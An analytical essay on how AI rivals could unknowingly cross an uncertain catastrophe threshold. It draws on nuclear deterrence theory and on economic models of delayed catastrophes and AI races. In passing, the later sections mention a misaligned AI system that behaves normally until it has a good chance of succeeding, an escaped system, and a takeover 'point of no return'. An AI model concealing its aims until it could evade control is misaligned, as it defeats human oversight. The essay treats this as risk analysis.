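# Uncertain catastrophe thresholds and unnoticed crossings in AI competition

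## The worry that rivals could cross a catastrophic line without seeing it

A catastrophe threshold is the level of some activity or capability beyond which a catastrophe becomes possible, much more likely or unavoidable. The companies and states competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) have reason to fear several catastrophes that would harm them all, such as a system that escapes human control, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. They can avoid whatever they think would cause one and still compete hard in everything else. Sub-threshold competition is rivalry at levels the rivals believe cannot cause catastrophe. The worry is that nobody can say where the threshold lies, so rivals who mean to stay below it could cross it without knowing at the time, which is called an unnoticed crossing.

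Much of the thinking about this problem comes from the study of nuclear rivalry, in which two sides that could destroy each other had to work out how far they could safely compete.

### The argument from shared danger

The optimistic view is that self-interest will restrain rivals. If a catastrophe would ruin every competitor, each has a reason to avoid it, even without trust, a treaty or goodwill. The model is nuclear rivalry, where a first strike amounts to suicide once both sides have second-strike forces (weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could answer it). American defense experts widely took this for granted by 1958, when Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for RAND, reported the general belief that the nuclear balance made aggression "irrational or even insane". Wohlstetter himself thought the balance was precarious.

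The record since then mostly supports the optimists. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) calls the absence of direct great-power conflict the defining feature of international politics since 1945. *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* (Krepon 2004) collects similar hopes for India and Pakistan. K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, expected a small arsenal on each side to make even conventional war less likely. Devin Hagerty wrote in 1998 that no law of international relations was more ironclad than the one that nuclear states do not fight wars with one another. A year later India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, in a conflict Krepon describes as less than a full-blown war but far more than the usual skirmishing.

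The same reasoning largely applies to AI. A company has no reason to win a race if winning destroys the company along with everyone else, and its rivals can work this out too. But the reasoning holds only if competitors can tell the catastrophic act from ordinary ones. A nuclear strike is conspicuous and somebody normally has to order it, whereas training a somewhat more capable model is a routine business decision. If one such decision were fatal, it might look just like the rest.

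### Why restraint at the top can permit risk below

When all-out war would be suicidal for both sides, each can feel freer to take risks in smaller conflicts. The political scientist Glenn Snyder explained why in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, a 2005 article in *International Security*, credits the essay as the original discussion of this idea. If both sides have secure second-strike forces, neither will start a nuclear war, and each knows that the other won't. An attacker who seizes a border district can then expect the victim to accept the loss or fight back with conventional weapons. The seizure is less risky than it would be if the nuclear balance were unstable. Later writers named this the stability-instability paradox.

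Krepon traces the idea back at least to 1954, when the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart argued that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. In Krepon's account, the paradox is that nuclear weapons channel rivalry into "safer" pursuits such as proxy wars, yet the rivals still avoid a major war. Krepon thought South Asia had amply confirmed that nuclear weapons add to tension. An Indian government committee that reviewed the Kargil fighting concluded that nuclear tests had not ruled out conventional war below "a given threshold", and that Pakistan had exploited the room this left. Krepon thought it was too early to say confidently whether India and Pakistan would keep avoiding a major war.

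*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* accepts that the paradox encouraged violence between the United States and the Soviet Union but denies that it explains the conflict between India and Pakistan. It is probably safest to assume that the paradox operates in some rivalries but not all.

Snyder's logic leaves open how anyone can use a threat of mutual destruction if carrying it out would be mad. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, answered with the "threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener takes a step that makes disaster somewhat more likely, through accident, panic, false alarm or misreading, rather than promising to destroy both sides. From then on, neither side fully controls the outcome. Limited war works this way, since each expansion raises the chance of a general war that both sides want to avoid.

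One of Schelling's illustrations is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the gun goes out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply, so the threat costs something even when it works. Schelling puts this cost into a formula. Let the threatener gain 1 from compliance and lose *Y* in a disaster. Let π be the probability that the threatener carries out the threat against an adversary who refuses, and *a*π the probability that disaster happens anyway to an adversary who complies. The threat is worth making only if

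(1 − *a*π) − *a*π*Y* > 0, which means *a*π < 1/(1 + *Y*).

If a crash is 99 times as bad as compliance is good, the gamble is worth taking only when the risk of a crash is below 1 percent. But the driver has to guess *a*, and a driver who guesses too low can take a bad bet without realizing it.

Snyder's and Schelling's points conflict. Snyder's attacker feels free to act at the lower level of conflict because it seems sealed off from the upper one. Schelling denies that it is sealed off, and rivals who agree with him have reason to be careful at the lower level too. This gives the optimists a second and better argument, that uncertainty about the line may itself keep people away from it. Schram holds that fear of unintended escalation, not the threat of a deliberate first strike, preserves the nuclear peace.

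A danger restrains only the people who perceive it. Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a "recognizable" risk, and observed that the same risk can also exist without anyone realizing it, as a by-product of steps that governments take for other reasons. Sub-threshold competition is therefore most dangerous when rivals wrongly believe that it is separate from the strategic level. Schelling never settled how far strategic stability is worth having. In a 2013 foreword quoted by NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, he was still asking whether it is "always, usually, or seldom, a good thing".

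### The objection as an argument

The case against relying on shared danger has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competitors who fear a shared catastrophe go on competing at levels they believe cannot cause it.
2. They do not know where the catastrophe threshold lies, and it may lie inside the range they believe safe.
3. Crossing it may produce no sign that they would recognize in time to turn back.
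4. So competitors who all want to avoid the catastrophe, and who all act on that wish, may still cause it.

The argument doesn't assume that any competitor is reckless or irrational, so appealing to self-interest doesn't answer it. It assumes threshold uncertainty, which means competitors don't know where the line is. This is different from impact uncertainty, which means not knowing how bad crossing the line would be. Two companies can agree that losing control of an AI system would destroy them both and still disagree about which system would cause it.

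The argument also shows only that an unnoticed crossing can happen, and gives no estimate of how likely one is. Optimists could argue that it is unlikely for several reasons. Competitors who know they are uncertain about the threshold could leave a wide margin. Research could find early-warning signals that narrow the range in which the threshold may lie before anyone crosses it. Or a small disaster might come before the large one and make the crossing obvious. But competition discourages wide margins. A company that uses half of the range it believes safe loses ground to a rival that uses nine-tenths, so companies are always under pressure to move toward the limit of what they currently believe is safe, wherever the real threshold may be.

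### Three routes to a crossing

The simplest way for a company to cross the line unnoticed is to underestimate what its model can do. Imagine that a company tests whether a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The model does badly, so the company releases it. Four months later, users find that it does far better when they split the task into small pieces and give it a laboratory database to search. The model could already do this on the day of release, but the company's test missed it because of poor elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability.

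Harm can also compound even when every measurement is correct. Suppose ten electricity companies each hand a little more of their grid control to AI agents, and each handover passes an honest safety review. The companies retire their human operators as they go. After the tenth handover, nobody in the region can restart the grid by hand, and a fault that would once have caused an evening's blackout now causes a collapse lasting months. The reviewers assessed each handover correctly, but nobody was responsible for assessing the combined effect.

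A state can misjudge escalation because it depends on how a rival will react. For example, one state's AI agent might map a rival's military network in what its operators consider routine spying. If the network also carries the rival's missile-warning data, the rival's commanders might take the intrusion for the start of an attack. Such escalation is called inadvertent, because one side has crossed a line it did not know mattered to the other. Historians argue most about the 1983 Able Archer exercise, a NATO rehearsal that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparation for war. Krepon considers the earliest years of a nuclear rivalry the most dangerous, because communication is unreliable and each side can see little of the other's forces. A young rivalry over military AI could well share both problems.

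These routes to an unnoticed crossing need different remedies. Better tests would reveal the hidden skill in the virus example, but they wouldn't help in the grid example, where no one has a count of the total. Neither remedy would have helped the spies, who needed to know what their rival feared.

### Four things called a threshold

People who discuss these dangers use "threshold" to mean at least four different things, and an argument that holds for one meaning can fail for another.

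A physical tipping point is a property of a system and doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) require a tipping point to have three properties: feedback that amplifies change, a threshold at which a small push has a large effect, and persistence, so that the change is hard to reverse. They express the feedback as Δ*x*(*t* + 1) = *g* × Δ*x*(*t*), where Δ*x* is a disturbance and *g* is the factor by which it grows or shrinks on each pass through the loop. The disturbance dies away if *g* is below 1 and grows if *g* is above 1.

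The formula also suggests why a crossing might go unnoticed. Suppose one system has *g* = 0.99 and another has *g* = 1.01. After ten rounds, the disturbance is 90 percent of its original size in the first and 110 percent in the second, a gap that ordinary noise could easily hide. After 500 rounds, it has almost vanished in the first and grown about 145-fold in the second. In a catastrophe of this kind, the trigger comes before the visible occurrence, and the delay can be very long. Abrams and colleagues note that the "abrupt" collapse of an ice sheet takes millennia. They add that the threshold is often not a single point. The stability of the Amazon rainforest depends on at least temperature, rainfall, dry-season intensity and deforestation, so the critical amount of any one of these shifts as the others change.

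The level of AI capability at which some harm becomes feasible is also a matter of fact, but a less clear-cut one. Whether a model can help an amateur make a virus depends on the model, the amateur's tools and patience, and how well laboratories and health services guard against misuse. The dangerous level can therefore fall while the model stays the same, for instance when somebody publishes a better tool for it to use.

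A rival's red line is an act that the rival says or privately believes it will answer with force. It exists in the minds of a few officials, who may keep it vague on purpose or may not know it themselves. Schelling argued that no government has a firm plan for every contingency, because a decision in a crisis can depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and what somebody decided on delegated authority. Even spying that uncovers a rival's plans can't reveal a decision the rival has not yet made.

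Finally, an AI company can write a trigger, usually called a capability threshold, into its own policy: if a model reaches a stated level of ability in tests, the company will apply stronger safeguards. The name makes the trigger easy to confuse with the level at which harm actually becomes feasible. The trigger is only a guess at that level, which the company makes in advance from limited evidence, based partly on what a test can measure and perhaps partly on what the business can bear. If a model stays below the trigger, the company has kept its rule, but this is evidence of safety only to the extent that the guess was good. Rewriting the policy can change the trigger, but it doesn't change the level at which harm becomes feasible.

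### Sharp lines and rising risk

Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that grows steeper toward the chasm, not as a line with a safe side, which is what talk of crossing a line suggests. In his account, neither the person standing on the slope nor the onlookers can be sure how great the risk of slipping is. A driver who threatens others by speeding up even depends on this uncertainty. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to skid at sixty, speeding up would frighten nobody, because everyone would know the driver would stop short.

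Where risk rises smoothly, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Schelling imagines exposing both sides to a 1 percent risk of enormous disaster for each week that a demand goes unmet. Over a year, that risk compounds to about 41 percent, though no single week marks the point where the situation became dangerous.

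Schram's model of conventional war between nuclear powers has the same structure. The war can end in a nuclear exchange, at a hazard rate *n*, or conventionally, at a rate α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α sets how quickly wars end. The probability of a nuclear exchange is *n* divided by the sum of the two rates. With invented weekly values of *n* = 0.01 and α = 0.05, an evenly matched war lasts 4.8 weeks on average and goes nuclear 4.8 percent of the time. If one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, these figures fall to about 1.8 weeks and 1.8 percent. The model has no catastrophic line, and the danger comes from how long the war lasts. Schram concludes that fear of a nuclear exchange can push a state toward a faster and more aggressive campaign, as with the Soviet repression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956. This counts against the expectation that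 shared danger produces restraint, but the result assumes that a rapid attack carries no extra nuclear risk of its own, which Schram leaves for later research to test.

If AI competition has no sharp threshold either, rivals could still run a higher risk than they realize, and for longer than they realize, because each further step looks acceptable compared with the last. A small overshoot would raise the odds of catastrophe only slightly, and every step back would lower them. But a halt would be harder to arrange than with a known threshold, which gives rivals an obvious place to stop. Without one, they have to agree on how much risk is too much, with no reliable measure of how much they are already running. A year without a catastrophe would not give them that measure. As Schelling remarked of crises that end without war, a person who survives one round of Russian roulette has learned very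 little about whether the game is dangerous.

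## Models of an unknown threshold whose crossing shows only later

The longer a catastrophe takes to appear after it is triggered, the weaker the evidence of safety from a year without one. Economists who study pollution, fisheries and pandemics have built models of this problem that define an unnoticed crossing exactly and give its probability. In each model, a single decision-maker, the planner, gains by pushing some level, such as emissions or infections, into an untried range without knowing where the catastrophe threshold lies.

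### When a crossing shows at once

The older models assume that the planner learns immediately when the threshold is crossed. *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) starts from the Tellico dam in Tennessee, which was almost complete in 1973 when a zoologist discovered an unknown fish, the snail darter, in the river it would turn into a reservoir. In the paper's model, farmers want a river's water and a species needs some of it to live. The species dies out as soon as the water falls below a critical level, and the planner knows only how likely each possible critical level is.

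If the threshold is fixed and a crossing is detected immediately, every level already survived is safe for good. For example, if the river once fell to three metres and the fish are still there, the critical level is no higher than three metres, and the planner can hold the river at that level forever without risk. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, express this as a hazard rate that is zero unless the stock is falling to a level it has never reached before. They also distinguish ignorance of a fixed threshold from randomness, such as weather that might set off an outbreak of disease. Schelling's Russian roulette is random, so a survivor faces the same danger in the next round.

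The planner should therefore hold the level steady if it lies within a certain range. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, find such a range for greenhouse gases, within which emissions should exactly match what nature removes. Raising the level isn't worth the risk of triggering the event, and lowering it adds no safety because the present level is already known to be safe.

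Some recent models still assume that crossing the threshold has an immediate effect. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) adds random shocks that the planner can't control, but the system still tips, and the planner's payoff changes, as soon as the resource reaches the threshold. Similarly, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) assumes that some measurable attribute of an AI system, such as its degree of misalignment, stays near zero below a critical value and jumps above it. If real AI systems behaved like this, a company's clean record would show that nothing it had built so far had crossed the threshold, and the worry about unnoticed crossings would mostly go away.

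### A delay between trigger and occurrence

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, think that the assumption of learning immediately that a threshold has been crossed fits the facts badly in most settings. Warming may already have doomed the Greenland ice sheet, but nobody can tell, because the melting comes long after the cause. They illustrate the delay with a skater who heads out from the shore over thinning ice. The first crack is the trigger. The ice breaks some time later, and how badly the skater fares depends on how far away the shore is by then. Unlike the skater, who can hear the crack, the planner in their model learns of the trigger only when the catastrophe occurs.

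The model has two unknowns, the threshold *S* and the delay between trigger and occurrence. *F*(*x*) is the planner's prior probability, held before any evidence comes in, that *S* lies below *x*. The delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ. A triggered catastrophe that is still pending therefore has the same chance of occurring in the next month, however long ago it was triggered.

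Let *M* be the highest level reached so far and *p* the probability, judged from the very beginning, that no catastrophe would have occurred by now. There are two ways to have survived. Either *S* is above *M* and nothing has been triggered, or *S* is below *M* and the delay is still running:

*p* = 1 − *F*(*M*) + ∫ e^(−λ(*t* − *T*(*S*))) d*F*(*S*), taken over all *S* below *M*,

where *t* is the present date and *T*(*S*) is the date at which the level first passed *S*. The legacy of the past is the probability that a catastrophe has already been triggered, given that none has yet occurred. Untriggered histories make up 1 − *F*(*M*) of the total *p*, so the legacy is whatever share remains:

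legacy = 1 − (1 − *F*(*M*))/*p*.

If there is no delay, *p* equals 1 − *F*(*M*) and the legacy is zero, which is Tsur and Zemel's case. Other models use only a hazard rate, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) does for loss of control over AI. Liski and Salanié read environmental models of this type as assuming that the trigger is already in the past, with only the date and the damage left open. These models therefore in effect set the legacy at one, while in Liski and Salanié's own model it can move between zero and one as evidence comes in.

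### A worked example

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the level is now 40, and λ is 0.2 a year, which makes the average delay five years. Of 1,000 worlds that share this history and differ only in where the threshold lies and how long the delay runs, 600 have a threshold above 40, so nothing has been triggered. In the other 400, the level has already passed the threshold.

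If the level climbed steadily from 0 to 40 over ten years, many of those 400 worlds crossed the line long ago, and catastrophe has already struck 227 of them. An observer who sees no catastrophe must be in one of the other 773 worlds. A catastrophe is on its way in 173 of these, so the legacy is 22 percent. If the same climb took only two years, catastrophe has not yet struck 330 of the 400 worlds, and the legacy is 330 out of 930, or 35 percent.

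| History | Probability of no catastrophe so far (*p*) | Legacy |
|---|---|---|
| Steady climb to 40 over ten years | 0.773 | 22% |
| Steady climb to 40 over two years | 0.930 | 35% |
| Sudden jump to 40, just now | 1.000 | 40% |
| Sudden jump to 40, then five quiet years | 0.747 | 20% |
| Sudden jump to 40, then ten quiet years | 0.654 | 8% |

The absence of a catastrophe so far is therefore weak evidence that none has been triggered after fast growth. After the two-year climb, a world that had already triggered a catastrophe would still look normal 82 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after the ten-year climb. The evidence gets stronger as time passes without a catastrophe. Five such years at 40 cut the legacy from 40 percent to 20 percent, although it takes about 21 years to bring it below 1 percent.

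The danger can also grow as years pass without a catastrophe. A planner who climbs four points a year and never sees a catastrophe has a legacy of 14 percent after five years, 22 percent after ten, 32 percent after fifteen and 50 percent after twenty. Each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the levels passed long ago were safe. But each year also adds new untested levels, and after a while the risk from these outweighs that evidence.

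### Caution and fatalism

Liski and Salanié prove that a planner who thinks a catastrophe is probably on its way should be more careful only if something can still reduce the damage.

One more step upward can hurt in two ways. If nothing has been triggered yet, the step may trigger it. The expected cost is *h* × *D*, where *D* is the damage a catastrophe would do and *h* is the chance, per unit of extra level, that the threshold lies just ahead. If a catastrophe is already pending, the step can't trigger it again and can only make it worse, at a cost of *D*′, the extra damage per unit of extra level. Where the planner stops climbing for good in the fatalistic case, the benefit of one more step equals

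λ/(λ + *r*) × [(1 − legacy) × *h* × *D* + legacy × *D*′],

where *r* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and the fraction in front allows for the damage arriving late. A higher legacy shifts weight from the first cost to the second.

If the damage hardly depends on the level when catastrophe strikes (*D*′ is small), stepping back does little to reduce it, and a higher legacy makes the next step seem less harmful. The best policy is then to climb for the benefits available before the catastrophe, and to climb further the more likely it is that the catastrophe is already coming. In the paper's simulated epidemic, where the catastrophe is a collapse of the health system, infections start at 32 on the model's scale. The planner would stop at 50 if sure that the collapse had not been triggered, and at 110 if sure that it had. In a stylized carbon-budget example where cutting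 emissions does little to reduce the damage, there is a critical legacy above which the best policy is to emit at the maximum rate forever, which makes the catastrophe certain.

The advice reverses when the damage rises steeply with the level. A planner who fears that a catastrophe is pending should then retreat, and the retreat should last longer when the legacy is higher. In the epidemic version, infections start at 230 and the planner imposes a complete lockdown. If the health system doesn't collapse, the legacy falls, the planner eases the lockdown, and infections climb back to 230 but no higher. In this case, a period without catastrophe justifies returning to the previous maximum but not exceeding it.

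Liski and Salanié suggest that these beliefs could explain why similar Nordic countries handled Covid-19 so differently. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially uncontainable, which they read as belief in a high legacy, while strict early measures in Finland and Norway seem to reflect belief in a low one. The model fits these cases only loosely, because in its fatalistic version the best path never brings infections down, and in its cautious version a low legacy calls for a shorter lockdown. They also don't measure what officials in any of these countries believed. Still, their explanation of how people with the same values can reach opposite policies is plausible, and it applies to any argument that begins "it is too late anyway".

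### Three effects when the planner cannot step back

*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a planner with fewer options. Actions pay off now and add to a stock that can't be reduced. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, catastrophe arrives at a constant rate and ends all further payoffs. The planner doesn't observe the crossing. The planner updates beliefs about the tipping point as in Liski and Salanié, so two planners with the same stock can rightly hold different beliefs if one reached it more recently. Three effects shape the planner's choices.

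The *irreversibility effect* limits action even when the planner knows exactly where the tipping point is. Every action permanently reduces the remaining distance to it, so a planner who cares about the future goes more slowly than one who considers only today's payoff.

The *pseudo-learning effect* arises because surviving makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead. A planner who believes this has more to lose by going on, and so slows down further. The learning is "pseudo" because the planner never finds out whether the tipping point is still ahead. People usually reason in the opposite direction, taking a run of safe years as permission to speed up.

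The *end-of-support effect* works in the opposite direction. If the tipping point must lie somewhere below a maximum level, a planner who gets close to that maximum has almost certainly passed it already. With little left to protect, the planner speeds up again.

A numerical example in the paper illustrates the first two effects. The tipping point is either at the start, with probability 0.9, or at a stock of 10. Someone who ignored the future would act at a constant rate of 2 and reach 10 at time 5. A planner who knew that the tipping point was at 10 would begin at a rate of 0.59 and reach it at time 24.7. The uncertain planner begins at 1.85, because there is probably nothing left to save. By time 2.2, survival alone has cut the probability of an early crossing from 90 to 50 percent. By time 4.9 it is about 6 percent, and from then on the uncertain planner acts more cautiously than the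 one who knew. But by then the stock has already covered much of the distance to 10, which it reaches at time 18.3.

In that example, the end-of-support effect raises the final action by only about five parts in a million. It becomes large when the tipping point could lie anywhere in a range. With the same payoffs and rates, a planner who would see the crossing at once slows to about 0.2 just below the top of the range, whereas a planner who can't see it is back near the full speed of 2. Hiding the crossing therefore removes restraint where the planner is most likely to have crossed already. This result requires a known upper limit. Under the one distribution they solve that has no upper limit, the planner drifts toward full speed over time but never reaches it.

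### Doubtful assumptions in the case of AI

These economists were writing about carbon, pollution and epidemics, so applying their results to AI is an inference, but the basic lesson probably carries over. AI capabilities have grown quickly, and many of the most capable systems are new. If an AI catastrophe can be pending for years, the absence of one so far is little evidence about those systems. Writing on AI contains a similar idea to the hidden trigger. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That could come years before anything as visible as the deployment of superhuman AI.

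The exact percentages carry over to AI much less well, because calculating them requires a prior and nobody has a reliable one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe in its main case and 25 percent as an alternative, but it presents both as scenario inputs, not estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that these were the prior probabilities that a sudden jump in capability had crossed the threshold. With an average delay of five years, the probability after five quiet years that the threshold had already been crossed (the legacy) would be 52 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second. Tsur and Zemel note that the planner may not know the right probability distribution at all, a general difficulty that economists call Knightian uncertainty.

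Even a prior that treats every level as equally likely to be the threshold depends on how the level is measured. Suppose the computing power behind the largest AI model has doubled every year for ten years, and the prior chance of having crossed the threshold is 40 percent. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any amount of computing power, half of the untested range was first reached in the past year, and the legacy is about 34 percent. If it is equally likely to be at any number of doublings, the same history is a steady climb, and the legacy is 22 percent. There is no obvious way to choose between the two priors.

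The constant delay rate is also doubtful. Liski and Salanié say that they assume it, along with the independence of delay and threshold, to keep the mathematics tractable. It may fit some dangers reasonably well. A power grid that nobody can restart by hand collapses when a serious fault occurs, and such faults might well occur at a roughly steady rate. The assumption fits a misaligned AI system much less well if the system behaves normally until it has a good chance of succeeding. The danger would then be low at first and rise as people gave the system more access, so the early quiet years would be weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies. In the extreme case where every catastrophe takes exactly six years to appear, five quiet years after a jump to 40 are no evidence at all, and the legacy stays at 40 percent instead of falling to 20.

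Optimists can use the same assumption in the other direction. If AI catastrophes tend to show themselves within about a year, five quiet years after the jump would cut the legacy from 40 percent to less than half of 1 percent. So much of the disagreement about what AI's record proves is about how long the delay is, which the record can't settle but outside evidence might. In both delay models the planner learns only from whether a catastrophe has occurred, whereas AI developers can also run tests and study smaller failures. Guillouet and Martimort suggest adding such signals, and expect that a planner would act less cautiously as evidence mounted that the tipping point had already passed.

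That conjecture is uncomfortable when applied to AI because it leads to fatalism again. Whether fatalism is ever the right response depends on whether people could still limit the harm after a catastrophe is triggered. A company can shut down a dangerous model that it keeps on its own servers, which favors caution, but stepping back achieves much less if it has published the model for anyone to download. Neither delay model allows anyone to stop a catastrophe once it has been triggered. With AI that might be possible, for instance by finding and stopping an escaped system before it does serious damage. That possibility would be a reason for restraint even at a high legacy, since further growth in capability could make the catastrophe harder to stop.

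The assumption of a single planner probably fits AI worst. Models with several players, such as Florian Diekert's, drop it. A single planner who chooses fatalism bears the whole loss, but an AI company that decides it is too late for caution keeps the extra profits of moving faster and shares the catastrophe with everyone else. The company therefore has a motive to believe in a high legacy whether or not the evidence supports one.

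Unlike a single planner, a competitor also doesn't know the whole history. The formula depends on the highest level anyone has reached, including in secret. Suppose a company has climbed steadily to 40 over ten years and calculates a legacy of 22 percent from its own record. If a rival has just jumped to 60 with an unreleased model, the true figure is 48 percent. The company's arithmetic is correct, but it can't observe anything that would reveal that its figure is wrong.

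## Models of rivals who share the catastrophe

A competitor that wants to stop short of a catastrophe has to guess what its rivals will do next. Stopping saves everyone if the rivals stop too, but if they carry on, the competitor may lose the market and face the same catastrophe anyway. Economists study such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. Their models of AI races give opposite results on whether self-interest holds rivals back, mostly because the models differ in what happens to a competitor that waits.

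An early and influential model is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team starts with some capability and chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's level of care, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Each team can improve its odds of winning by being slightly less careful, which gives the others a reason to do the same. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely in this model. The teams choose only once, so they can't use the information to restrain each other, only to judge how much care they must give up to win. In later models, where competitors watch each other and respond,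 information usually helps.

### When rivals see a crossing at once

Not knowing where the threshold lies can help rivals cooperate. In 2017 Florian Diekert modeled several users of a shared resource that collapses for good if their total use passes an unknown threshold. Everyone sees a collapse immediately, so any level of use they have already survived is safe, as in Tsur and Zemel's models. Diekert found that if this safe level is valuable enough, the users can all stay at it without a treaty, and that staying there is also best for them as a group.

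Suppose two fishing companies have safely caught 80 tons a year, split equally, and the threshold above which the fishery collapses is equally likely to lie anywhere from 80 to 100 tons. A company that catches one more ton runs a 5 percent risk of losing its own 40 tons a year forever. It would expect to lose about two tons a year to gain one, so it doesn't catch more. If the safe catch is only 60 tons and the threshold could lie anywhere from there to 100, the extra ton carries a 2.5 percent risk of losing 30, an expected loss of 0.75 tons, so the company catches it. A single owner would risk all 60 tons, an expected loss of 1.5, and wouldn't catch the extra ton. Shared danger therefore restrains rivals who already have a lot to lose, though less than it would restrain a single owner.

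This depends on the collapse being immediate. If the fish died out five years after the crossing, the company would catch extra fish for five years before losing them all. Real people may also do worse than the users in Diekert's model, as Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's laboratory groups did when they faced an uncertain threshold.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes similar assumptions about two AI firms. Each firm's technology advances at a fixed speed until the firm stops for good. Only the leader's progress creates risk, and the risk ends when that progress stops, so it is as if disaster struck when the technology crossed an unknown threshold. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before the point where the hazard rate equals the proportional gain in profit from advancing slightly further than the rival. A firm can safely stop there because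 once its rival sees it stop, the rival no longer gains by continuing.

By that point the firms may already have taken an enormous risk. In one of the paper's examples, the profit of a firm that is level with its rival grows at a rate of 0.8 per unit of technology, and 0.5 of this comes from taking market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.8 at a technology level of about 3.5. Firms that stop there have run a cumulative 78 percent risk of disaster. If market shares were fixed, they would stop at a level of about 1, after running a 22 percent risk. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that rivals can restrain themselves as the optimists expect and still probably cause the catastrophe.

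### Three regimes

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which two firms can slow down, pause and speed up again. Each firm raises its capability at a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and the capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents progress in AI safety research and in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* less than one. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever arrives at a hazard rate λ. The safety threshold is therefore a catastrophe threshold that rises as people learn to manage more capable systems.

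Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate

e^(α*A* − β*B*),

so its own progress raises profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Firms can race at full speed forever, or they can pace, which means moving up with the safety threshold at speed *g* and running no risk. If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, it normally waits for the other to catch up.

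In the simplest case, the hazard is the same everywhere above the safety threshold. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5. When both firms race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β = 1, and when both pace, it grows half as fast. Racing together adds 0.5 to the growth rate and λ to the risk, so both firms prefer it if λ is below 0.5. In general, this lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The upper cutoff is the hazard λ above which a leader does better by slowing down, even if its rival always races. If the leader slows to the safe speed for a moment, it gives up α(1 − *g*) = 1.0 in growth and avoids the hazard λ, so the cutoff is λ = 1.0. The table shows the value of each course per unit of starting profit, at a discount rate of 3.

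| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium | Average wait for disaster if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only | 0.83 |

In the middle regime, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of starting profit, against 0.3448 for racing immediately. This tiny difference is enough to keep the race going. Firms can escape the race if each expects the other to pace, for instance because both have threatened to race forever if either stops pacing.

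If the hazard is high, the firms can keep to a safe pace indefinitely, but if it is low, they race, and because the hazard never goes away, disaster is eventually certain. A moderately dangerous technology can therefore do more harm than a very dangerous one, because its danger is too small to deter the firms from racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If *g* were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also makes pacing easier to sustain when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold.

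Firms that have crossed the threshold may not go back even after they notice. If they pause, they give up growth and remain exposed until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.8, two tied firms pause only if they are less than about 0.05 above the threshold, a distance they cover in a tenth of a unit of time when racing. If they discover the crossing later than that, they keep racing under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

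### Firms that misjudge the danger

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms observe the safety threshold at all times and know the hazard above it, so their results can't show that rivals would stop at a threshold they can't see. We can still infer from the results what firms with mistaken beliefs would do.

Suppose the true hazard is 1.2 but both firms believe it is 0.3, so they race, as in the first row of the table. They expect racing to be worth 0.43, but it is worth only 0.31, which is 22 percent less than pacing. Disaster arrives after 0.83 units of time on average, instead of the 3.3 they expect. Neither firm is reckless given what it believes, and both would have paced if they had known the true hazard.

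A mistake about where the threshold lies is harder to notice, because the firms can pace and still be in danger. Suppose they place it 0.2 too high. Both keep to the speed they think is safe, and each can verify that the other does too, so both believe they are running no risk. But they are above the true threshold the whole time. If the hazard there is constant, disaster comes just as soon as if they had raced.

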